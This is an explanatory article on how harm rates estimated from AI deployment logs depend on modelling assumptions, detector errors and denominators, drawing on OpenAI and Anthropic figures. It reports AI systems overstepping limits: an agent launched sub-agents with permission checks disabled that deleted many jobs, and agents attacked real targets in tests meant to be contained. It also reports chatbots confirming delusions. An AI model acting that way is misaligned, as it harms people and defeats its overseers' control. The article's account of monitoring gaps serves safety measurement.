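# How far risk estimates from AI deployment data depend on modelling assumptions

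## What does it mean for a risk estimate to depend on a model?

A risk estimate for an AI system is a number for how often the system fails or causes harm, such as a share of conversations or an expected count of injuries per year. Before a release, developers get these numbers from tests under controlled conditions. Afterwards they can also use deployment data, which are records of the system's real use, such as conversation logs, logs of AI agents' actions, crash reports and incident reports. Turning these records into a risk estimate requires assumptions, and statisticians call a set of such assumptions a model. AI engineers also use "model" for the trained network inside a product like ChatGPT, but here the word has only its statistical meaning, and "the AI system" means the product with its safeguards and tools. A risk estimate depends on its model to the extent that a different set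 of assumptions would have given a different number while being equally defensible and fitting the records equally well.

### The records and who holds them

Most deployment data sit with the companies that run the AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compiles the difficulties practitioners have with monitoring, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. Access to data comes up repeatedly. A developer may not know how its business customers use its system unless they monitor that use and report back. Activity logs can contain personal data that nobody may legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to enterprise customers can also block sharing. Some developers publish summaries of use, for instance from Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns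 in conversations without exposing individual ones. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's builders warn that those patterns may not carry over to other AI systems.

Outsiders mostly have to work from incident databases, which volunteers and institutions compile from news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count from such a database is not a rate, because it mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the AI systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the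 twelve were individual cases, so the large totals must come from entries that cover many cases, one of which rests on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Reporting laws will not solve this problem soon. The EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents to authorities but gives them no mandate to publish the reports, and the Californian and New York statutes cover only a handful of frontier developers and the most serious events.

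### A million conversations

Suppose a developer draws 1,000,000 conversations at random from everything its AI system logged last month and runs a detector over them. A detector is anything that labels a record as harmful or harmless, such as a classifier, a prompted language model or a person. The detector flags 1,000 conversations as harmful. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of opportunities for them, so the naive estimate is 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The textbook standard error for a proportion, √(p(1−p)/n), is about 0.003 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.094% to 0.106%.

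To interpret that narrow interval, the analyst needs a target quantity, which is the exact rate or probability of interest, with its event, unit, population and period stated. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for writing one down: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur per this length of time? One set of logs can supply several quite different targets. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental-health AI product, reports three separately for missed signs of suicide risk or self-harm: a rate only among sessions that one automated check flagged and another missed, a count of confirmed failures across the sampled sessions, and an upper bound for all conversations from a separate random sample of 600. It also lists rates that it does not estimate, including the rate for users who never consented to share their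 data.

### The past share, the next conversation, the coming year

People could quote the 0.1% as the share of last month's logged conversations that were harmful, the probability that the next conversation will be harmful, or a forecast of the amount of harm over the coming year. Each interpretation needs more assumptions than the one before it.

The past share needs the fewest assumptions. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, called a study "enumerative" if its purpose is to count how many units on a list belong to some class, and "analytic" if its purpose is to act on the process that produced them and so improve future output. He treated a study as enumerative if a complete count would answer its question. A complete count would give the past share, provided that someone has defined harm and that the detector recognises it. Taking a random sample adds sampling error,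 which the developer can make as small as its budget allows.

Counting the harmful conversations in a log is not enough to estimate the risk of the next one. Deming (1941) made the same point about factories. Even if you test every article made last month, you have only a sample of what the same machines would have produced under the same conditions. If pᵢ is the probability that conversation i is harmful, the log gives evidence about the average of p₁ to pₙ. It puts no limit on pₙ₊₁, the probability for the next conversation, unless we assume that pₙ₊₁ is related to the earlier probabilities. The usual assumption is stationarity, which means that the probability of failure does not change over the period studied or predicted. This is a strong assumption for a product that its developer may update next week and whose users keep finding new uses for it.

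Sometimes the assumption is sound, but the reasons for believing it come from outside the data. Deming describes a railway that hauled iron ore pellets, where two years of tests showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The engineers and accountants used this result because their knowledge of railways made them confident that it would hold the next year and the year after. Deming says statistical theory could not have predicted that the result would hold. He criticised an airline for writing to him that nine of its aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service, since past tests cannot cover all future conditions.

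Expected harm over the coming year requires stationarity for longer, or else a forecast of how the rate will change, and it brings in two further quantities. In its simplest form,

expected harm = N × p × s,

where N is the number of conversations in the year, p the probability that one is harmful, and s the average damage when one is. N is a business forecast. The value of s may hang on a few terrible cases that one month's log does not contain. Even the multiplication is an assumption, since it goes wrong if the quantities move together, for example if growth in use comes mainly from people at higher risk. With 500 million conversations, a steady 0.1% means 500,000 harmful ones. If the rate drifts up to 0.2% as new groups take up the product, it means a million, and last month's log cannot rule that out.

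### Two curves through the same points

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) gives a way to measure model dependence. If two models predict g₁(x) and g₂(x) for the outcome at a point x, model dependence at x is the distance between the predictions, |g₁(x) − g₂(x)|. Both models must be plausible, which means that they fit the data reasonably well and about equally well near the centre of the data, or near the centre of a large enough cluster of data close to x. This condition is needed because one can always find a bad model that disagrees with a good one. *Matching as Nonparametric Preprocessing for Reducing Model Dependence in Parametric Causal Inference* (Ho, Imai and colleagues, 2007) uses the same definition for estimates of causal effects.

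Suppose the million conversations run from 1 to 10 turns, with 100,000 at each length, and that longer conversations are flagged more often. One analyst fits a straight line, predicting 45 + 10x flags per 100,000 conversations of x turns. Another fits a gentle curve, 49 + 7.5x + 0.25x².

| Turns | Straight line (flags per 100,000) | Curve (flags per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 57 |
| 5 | 95 | 93 |
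| 10 | 145 | 149 |
| 20 (no data) | 245 | 299 |
| 50 (no data) | 545 | 1,049 |

The line and the curve both give a total of about 1,000 flags. Within the range of the data, they never differ by more than 4 per 100,000, while chance alone would move the count at a typical length by about 10, so we can't tell from the log which is right. At 50 turns, one gives nearly twice the rate of the other. At 1,000 turns, the line gives 10% and the curve gives 258%, which is impossible, but the curve's failure is not evidence that the line's figure is right. Estimates for long conversations matter because in many of the suicides that Mengesha and colleagues discuss, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbot.

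King and Zeng prove that two models' predictions can differ more as distance from the data grows. If the models predict about the same value at the centre of the data, and their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance, then at distance d from the centre the predictions can differ by at most about (L₁ + L₂) × d. This is an upper bound, so the models may still agree far from the data, but fitting the data no longer ensures that they do.

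The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the model has the wrong shape. An interval around the straight line at 50 turns is correct if the relationship really is straight, and it does get wider away from the data, but the true value can lie far outside it if the relationship bends. Searching harder for the best-fitting model doesn't help, because there are no observations at 50 turns to compare the candidates against. The analyst needs better data, better theory or a different question. Linear and quadratic models can even give effects in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues built an artificial data set in which a linear model puts the effect of a treatment at +0.05 and a quadratic one at −0.04, largely because some untreated cases lay far outside the range of the treated ones. If the treatment were a new safeguard and the outcome were the harm rate, an analyst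 using the linear model would report that the safeguard raised the rate, while one using the quadratic model would report that it lowered it.

In a companion article, *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, King and Zeng applied their tests to research on the effects of democracy and of UN peacebuilding. They found that many scholars had drawn conclusions that depended more on modelling assumptions than on data.

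### Why a bigger sample may not help

The developer could collect more conversations. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred million conversations would shrink the interval tenfold, to between 0.0994% and 0.1006%. Whether this brings the analyst any closer to the target quantity depends on whether the target is identified, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix it at one value. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Manski quotes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, proposed imagining infinite data, so that any remaining doubt could not be due to a finite sample.

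In the invented case, suppose that a fifth of last month's conversations are missing from the log because the users opted out, and that the developer wants to estimate the share of all conversations that the detector would flag. The developer knows that the detector flags exactly 0.1% of the logged conversations. The overall share is then 0.08% if the detector would flag none of the missing conversations, and 20.08% if it would flag all of them. Logging more conversations would not narrow this range if a fifth were still missing, but an assumption about the missing ones would. If the analyst assumes that the detector would flag them at no more than ten times the logged rate, the top of the range falls to 0.28%. If she assumes that they are just like the logged ones, she gets a single figure, 0.1%.

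The economist Charles Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, he writes that stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that deserve less belief. He thinks researchers too often choose the powerful conclusion. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and blames incentives, since both the public and the profession reward definite answers. In the opt-out case, 0.1% would make a better headline than "between 0.08% and 20.08%". The wide range is hardly useful for a decision, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption about the missing users.

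### What "model-free" can mean

An estimate that needed no model would therefore be very attractive, and people describe some estimates as model-free. The term can mean at least three things, and an estimate may be model-free in one sense but not another.

**No assumed mathematical form.** King and Zeng use "model-free inference" in this sense. When many records match the case in question exactly, an analyst can average their outcomes without fitting a line or curve. The flag rate at five turns, for example, is the share of the 100,000 five-turn conversations that were flagged. But exact matches run out quickly as variables are added. In an example from Ho and colleagues, one variable with ten categories requires ten separate averages, and two such variables require a hundred. A conventional linear model estimates three numbers instead of that hundred and removes the other 97 by assumption.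 In a randomised experiment, where chance decides which users get a new safeguard, a comparison of the two groups comes out almost the same whatever form the analyst chooses.

Some risk estimates need no assumptions beyond random sampling. Statisticians call this design-based inference. Its validity depends on how the records were drawn, and it needs no account of how they arose. The interval from 0.094% to 0.106% qualifies if the draw was random and the target is the share of last month's logged conversations that this particular detector would flag. It no longer qualifies if the target is the share that were harmful. Even design-based inference needs assumptions about the population and the sampling process, as Manski (2003) insists all inference does in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*.

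An analyst can estimate risk without a theory of the system that produced the data, but the estimate may still depend on assumptions. Enumerative studies are done to find out, in Deming's words, "merely how many". A census taker does not need to know why people live where they do, and an analyst can count flags without knowing why the AI system writes harmful replies. But someone who projects last month's rate of 0.1% onto next month relies on stationarity, even with no theory of the AI system. So does someone who forecasts with a flexible machine-learning method that assumes hardly any mathematical form, unless the method includes some other assumption about how the future will differ from the past.

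### What the narrow interval leaves open

The interval in the invented example allows for one source of error, the luck of which million conversations the developer happened to draw. It would be exactly as narrow whatever the answers to these questions:

- How many of the 1,000 flagged conversations were really harmful, and how many harmful ones did the detector miss among the other 999,000?
- Who decided what counts as harm, and would a second person have decided the same way?
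- Is a conversation the right unit? If a few dozen persistent users produced half the flags, the rate per user looks quite different.
- What happened in conversations that never reached the log, or after a logged conversation ended?
- Has the developer changed the AI system since last month, or have different people started to use it?
- How bad were the 1,000, and did the month include anything like the worst that the AI system could do?

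## What choices turn deployment logs into a harm rate?

Before a company publishes a harm rate, someone has to answer most of these questions, and another analyst could reasonably answer them differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Their best-known figures, 0.07% and 0.076% respectively, are close but measure almost unrelated things.

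### What counts as harm

OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users active in a given week who show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is a fact about the users. Such symptoms exist in every society, as OpenAI points out, so a chatbot that always replied perfectly would still have a figure like this one. A harm rate would also need to include how often the AI system replies badly to these people:

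harmful share of messages = (share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania) × (share of those that get a bad reply).

OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages contain such signs. It also says that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies falling short of its desired behaviour by 65% in recent real traffic, which could mean a fall from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to 1.05%. The company does give an absolute figure for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, in which the updated system behaved as desired 92% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 8% by 0.01% would not give a reliable estimate of eight bad replies per million messages, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to go wrong and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

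Someone also has to decide which replies are bad. OpenAI judges them against its own written guides, which it calls taxonomies. When it asked clinicians to rate replies as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, so for roughly one reply in four, the rating depended on which clinician OpenAI asked.

Sharma and colleagues set out to measure the AI system's effect on the user. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly count disempowerment *potential*, meaning conversations in which one of these things could happen. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes what patients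 understand about their own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests. The researchers count disempowerment as *actualized* only when the conversation contains some sign that it happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

The study rates the potential for reality distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, while confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information is severe. The 0.076% figure is the share of conversations rated severe. The study also describes 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If these all came from its main sample of 1.5 million, including moderate cases would raise the rate to at least 0.48%, about six times as high.

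So a user in a manic episode who gets a careful reply counts towards OpenAI's 0.07% but would not count towards the 0.076%. If Claude gives a healthy user an invented fact, that user could count towards the 0.076% only.

### Messages, users and weeks

OpenAI gives each of its estimates in two units:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
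| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For psychosis and mania, the user rate is seven times the message rate, although both describe the same traffic. Among a million weekly users who send an average of m messages each, 700 users and 100 × m messages would show signs. If all of those messages came from those users, each of the 700 would have sent an average of m/7 of them. That is ten messages each if m is 70, but only one if m is seven. OpenAI does not give m, so a reader can't tell whether each person typically shows signs in many messages or just one. A company would want the user rate to estimate how many people might need a crisis line, and the message rate to estimate how many messages its reviewers must read.

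The suicide row does not support the same calculation, because its user and message figures count different events. A user counts if their conversations include *explicit* indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while a message counts if it has *explicit or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, which is a wider class. Adding up the rows also does not give the share of users with any of the three signs, because some users show more than one. The overlap is unknown, so that share could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

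Changing the period matters even more. Suppose the same people used ChatGPT every week of the year and 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania each week. The yearly share would be 0.07% if they were the same people every week, and 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%, if nobody showed signs in more than one week. Episodes of illness often last for more than a week, so the yearly share is presumably somewhere in between, but measuring it would require following accounts over time. Sharma and colleagues could not do this even for a single week, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Their 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, which might have come from 1,140 people or from far fewer.

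OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers, and that its estimates may change materially as its taxonomies, methods and users' behaviour change. At a rate of 0.01%, for example, one extra false alarm in every 10,000 harmless messages would double the figure. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

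### From 1.5 million conversations to 0.076%

Sharma and colleagues took 1.5 million consumer conversations from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025 and processed them with Clio in four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap AI system, screened out conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical work. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers think Claude should not empower people to do harm.
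2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger system, rated the remaining conversations for severity. It rated the three kinds of distortion potential and four "amplifying factors", such as the user's vulnerability, which may make disempowerment more likely. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actualized disempowerment.
3. Opus 4.5 wrote structured descriptions of how Claude and the user had behaved.
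4. An algorithm grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone verbatim.

The rates come from the screening and the ratings. The later stages produced the study's descriptions of what goes wrong, such as long conversations in which Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that government agencies or colleagues were conspiring against them.

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small. The standard 95% interval around the 0.076% rate runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. The screening stage could introduce a larger error. In the researchers' check, it kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe potential or amplifying factor. If it dropped a tenth of the conversations with severe reality distortion potential, the corrected rate would be 0.076% / 0.9, or about 0.084%, which is outside that interval. It may well have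 dropped fewer, since the 90% figure includes moderate cases and severe ones are probably easier to spot.

The researchers also compared Opus 4.5's ratings with people's, and over 95% fell within one severity level of the human rating. This is reassuring about gross errors but less so about the 0.076%, which covers only severe cases. On a four-level scale, a detector that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the truth for all but the severe cases.

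### Which traffic the figure covers

The study covers one week of consumer use, with about 60% of the conversations on a single system, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rates also depend on what people happened to be using Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and had moderate or severe disempowerment potential in less than 1% of them. For relationships and lifestyle the figure was about 8%. Any overall rate is an average of this kind:

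overall rate = sum over topics of (topic's share of traffic × rate within the topic).

If programmers stopped using Claude.ai, the overall rate would rise, even though Claude would be treating every remaining user exactly as before.

Sharma and colleagues suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and apply their rates to it, getting about 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. They call 100 million conservative because ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users. But the 76,000 figure also assumes that the hypothetical chatbot's users talk about the same mix of topics as Claude's. If, for simplicity, none of the severe reality distortion cases came from software development, the rate in the other 60% of Claude's traffic would be 0.127%, and a chatbot with only 10% software conversations would have about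 114,000 such cases a day. The extrapolation also assumes that the other chatbot would respond to a deluded user as Claude does. The researchers present the figure as conditional, and it is a reasonable indication of scale, but it is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

The mix of users in the data can also change over time. In a separate set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate, the researchers found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Different users may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more and confide in it more. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the increase, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to those models.

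Companies often monitor different parts of their traffic at very different rates, which doesn't bias the harm rate as long as the analyst corrects for it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal security blog, reports that automated monitors of Anthropic's internal traffic read 25% of the consequential actions that AI agents take through common coding tools, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of most of what remains. If a monitor reads a random fraction f of some traffic, each harmful record it finds stands for 1/f records, so the estimated total is the sum of 1/f over everything found. For example, ten finds at 25% would stand for 40 records, and a single find at 0.2% would stand for 500. Someone who counted only the finds would report eleven incidents instead of 540, and would think the problem lay mostly with the coding tools. The weighted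 estimate is also uncertain, since 500 of the 540 come from one record. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Weighting by 1/f cannot correct for traffic that nobody samples, because f is then zero. The same post describes how an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

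### A false assumption about the AI system

Even a complete log is misleading if the system that produced it was not working as the analyst thinks. Anthropic uses classifiers meant to block any exchange in which its systems would help someone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that these classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people hired through outside vendors had generated around 133 million exchanges on those platforms. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged.

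The classifier's records for those eleven months showed no flags in 133 million exchanges. They would have looked the same if the classifier had been working and had found nothing to flag. Anyone estimating a misuse rate from these records would therefore have had to assume that the classifier was on, and could not have checked this from its output, because one setting controlled both the classifier and its output.

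Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could have Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in the period for harmful biological content. Constantin reports that Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to elicit bad behaviour, and 62 others. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

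Dividing the 62 transcripts by the 133 million exchanges gives a rate of about one in two million, but the units don't match, because one transcript can contain many exchanges. Dividing by the 50,000 people gives at most 0.12%, or about one person in 800. The better unit depends on how someone would misuse the system. Anthropic reasons that serious help with a weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks, in which case a few stray exchanges matter little and the person is the natural unit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks an attacker might be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve. If he is right, even one missed exchange could matter, and a low rate per exchange is less reassuring.

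In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to "low". *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the April 2026 safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the earlier rating as "very low but not negligible". Constantin describes the change as a downgrade of the safety verdict Anthropic gave itself in February. The review had found no misuse, so the increase can't be a response to observed harm. Mowshowitz says the company's main worry was that the gap made other mistakes of the same kind more likely, and he agrees. This seems the right way to update. The 62 transcripts are weak evidence about attackers, but the failure went unnoticed for eleven months, which is quite good evidence about how far to trust the company's other assumptions about its own safeguards.

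Unread transcripts create a similar problem. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office concerns cases in which Claude attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be contained. By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A count of known incidents in June would have been zero, even though the transcripts already contained evidence of at least one.

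### What happened outside the log

Most of the harms people care about happen after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). They found no actualized value judgment distortion. The intervals cover only sampling error, so they don't account for people who acted on Claude's advice and regretted it but never came back to say so, or who never realised that anything had gone wrong.

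The researchers therefore say that their figures are probably lower bounds. If only one in five affected people mentioned it to Claude, for instance, the true rate of actualized reality distortion would be 0.24%. But the lower bound also depends on the assumption that false alarms don't outnumber missed cases. Some users invent stories or play roles, and Opus 4.5 might mistake a fictional regret for a real one.

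Another difficulty is that bad outcomes would also occur without AI. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that even a perfectly measured rate of adverse outcomes per AI-assisted decision in hospitals would not show that the AI had caused them, because that requires a comparison with care given without AI. Logs have the same limitation, since they cover only the people who used the system and don't show how those people would have fared without it.

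### Counts with no denominator

The incident counts on which outsiders rely usually come without a denominator, which Santoro, a professor of management, calls the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Such a count mixes three things, as Mengesha and colleagues noted, and one can write it as their product:

C = N × p × r,

where C is the number of incidents in the database, N the number of opportunities for harm, p the harm rate, and r the share of harms that reach the database. If use had tripled and the chance of a report had doubled, the rise from two to twelve in their chatbot self-harm entries would have happened with no change in p. The harm rate is not identified without outside information about N and r.

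A change in reporting habits alone can therefore produce an apparent crisis. After a well-publicised lawsuit, journalists look for similar cases and families recognise what happened to them, so r goes up. It can also go down if editors tire of the subject and stop covering cases they would have put on the front page a year earlier.

For driverless cars, companies can record the miles driven, but in most other areas even the right denominator is in dispute. For deepfakes, Santoro suggests counting synthetic files, the people exposed to them, or the settings in which one could do damage, but no registry counts any of these. For hiring, he cites a Harvard Business School report's estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. That estimate doesn't measure how many individual decisions AI shaped, which is needed to calculate a discrimination rate.

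Medical records are better, but an analyst still has at least three denominators to choose from. Suppose a hospital has ten adverse outcomes in a year, along with 2,000 patient encounters in which an AI system was active, 10,000 decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, and 400,000 AI outputs, most of which no clinician ever saw. The rate is 0.5% per encounter, 0.1% per decision and 0.0025% per output. A vendor would presumably prefer the rate per output because it is the lowest. Santoro argues that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible. Because an average can hide a group that fares much worse, Santoro also argues that regulators should require separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, whichever denominator they adopt.

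The count depends on what the compilers call an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access allowed. AI agents acted against real targets in ten of the runs, taking 19 distinct actions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Compilers could record this as one incident, ten or 19. The classifier gap is even harder to count, because it would not appear on a list of proven harms but would surely belong on a list of hazards, either as one entry or as 133 million unprotected exchanges.

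Some databases mix harms and hazards. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry about the publication of Anthropic's risk report. Such publications may be worth tracking, but anyone who measured harm by the number of entries would count a company's warning about risk as an injury and penalise companies that disclose more.

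Company totals can be just as hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported 5,005 "pieces of content" to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it lists 12,614 reports from matching uploads against known material and 2,018 from a classifier for previously uncatalogued material. Anthropic counted pieces of content in the first period and reports in the second, and a single report might cover several pieces, so the apparent near-tripling may not reflect the actual change. Even if the units matched, an increase could have come from more abusers, more users overall, or better detection.

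## How do errors in detecting harm change the rate?

Every detector misses some harmful records, which lowers the measured harm rate, and flags some harmless ones, which raises it. An analyst can correct for both errors if she knows the detector's recall, which is the share of harmful records it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless records it flags.

### Correcting the flagged rate

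Harmful conversations add recall × true rate to the flagged rate. Harmless ones add false positive rate × (1 − true rate). So

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. It works only if the detector flags a larger share of harmful records than of harmless ones, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

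In the invented example, the detector flagged 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. The true rate could be any of these:

| Recall | False positive rate | True rate | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05% | 0.056% | 556 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.5% | 5,000 |

In the first row, the detector catches 500 of the 556 harmful conversations and adds 500 false alarms. In the second, all 1,000 flags are false alarms. In the third, every flag is right, but the detector misses 4,000 harmful conversations.

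All three rows fit the log perfectly, so the flagged rate alone does not identify the harm rate, and the analyst needs evidence about the detector to choose between them. The sampling interval of 0.094% to 0.106% excludes all three true rates. If she knows nothing about the detector, she can't rule out a true rate of 100%, because a detector with a recall of 0.1% would flag one conversation in a thousand if every conversation were harmful.

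A false positive rate above 0.1% would give a negative estimate of the harm rate. A rate cannot be negative, so this result would mean that the analyst had measured the false positive rate on unrepresentative conversations or had been unlucky with a small sample.

### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Each day the company draws a random sample of viewed content, and a language model labels it. The researchers work out how far labelling errors push the measured rate from the true one:

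relative error = (false positive rate / true rate) − (miss rate + false positive rate),

where the miss rate is one minus recall. Missed cases can lower the measured rate by 100% at most, but the first term grows without limit as the true rate falls. With a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 0.9, the measured rate is 90% too high. Cutting recall to 0.5 takes 40 points off the error, so the measured rate is still 50% too high. In a million conversations of which 1,000 are harmful, there are 999,000 chances for a false alarm and only 1,000 for a miss. The rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published, at around 0.07%, are low enough for this to matter.

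The two kinds of error cancel when

true rate = false positive rate / (miss rate + false positive rate).

The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below the point where missed harms and false positives cancel, and too low when it is above that point. For a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the errors cancel at a true rate of about 1%. The point can be much higher for a worse detector. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a language model that marks answers, passing 30% of the bad ones and failing 10% of the good ones. Its errors cancel when 25% of the answers are bad, and its raw scores are too generous when more than 25% are bad.

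A study of agent skills happened to land almost exactly on the point where the errors cancel. Skills are packages of instructions and code that people download to give AI agents new abilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 of them from two online marketplaces, and their detector found security vulnerabilities in 26.1%. To check it, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The detector had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills, a recall of 82.5%, and had wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 safe ones, a false positive rate of 5.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives

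(26.1% − 5.8%) / (82.5% − 5.8%) = 26.5%.

The detector makes many mistakes, but the correction is small because the vulnerable skills it misses nearly balance its false alarms. The two cancel when the true rate is about 25%. If only 1% of skills had been vulnerable, the detector would have flagged about 6.6% of all skills. The estimate of 26.5% is less certain than 31,132 skills might suggest, because it depends on the 200 labels. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%. The error formula in Dobi and colleagues' paper gives a slightly wider one, about 21.5% to 31.5%.

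A detector's accuracy is the share of its labels that are right, but it doesn't show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares prompts for language models used as judges. In one task, a longer prompt barely changed accuracy, which went from 96.6% to 96.0%. But lenient errors (misses) fell from 81.3% of all errors to 52.4%, so the number of strict errors (false alarms) roughly tripled, from about 76 to about 226. A developer who rewrote its detector's prompt in this way could see its measured harm rate jump while the detector's accuracy and the AI system stayed much the same.

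Measuring a tiny false positive rate requires labelling many conversations. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 harmless conversations should produce about five false alarms, but chance could easily make it two or nine. In the invented example, two would give a corrected harm rate of 0.089%, and nine would give 0.011%. Partly for this reason, Dobi and colleagues normally report Pinterest's uncorrected rate. They tune the labelling prompt to keep false positives down and apply the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a flagged rate of 0.1%, that would be about one false alarm per 10,000 harmless conversations.

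A developer can remove false alarms more easily by having people read every flagged conversation, since there are only 1,000 in the invented example. If the readers confirm 500, the true rate for that sample is at least 0.05%, and the developer doesn't need to estimate a false positive rate. Missed cases are harder to find, because the first row of the table has only 56 among 999,000 unflagged conversations, or about one in 18,000. False alarms therefore distort a raw rate more than misses do, but misses are likely to be the larger source of error once people have checked the flags.

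### A judge that found no failures

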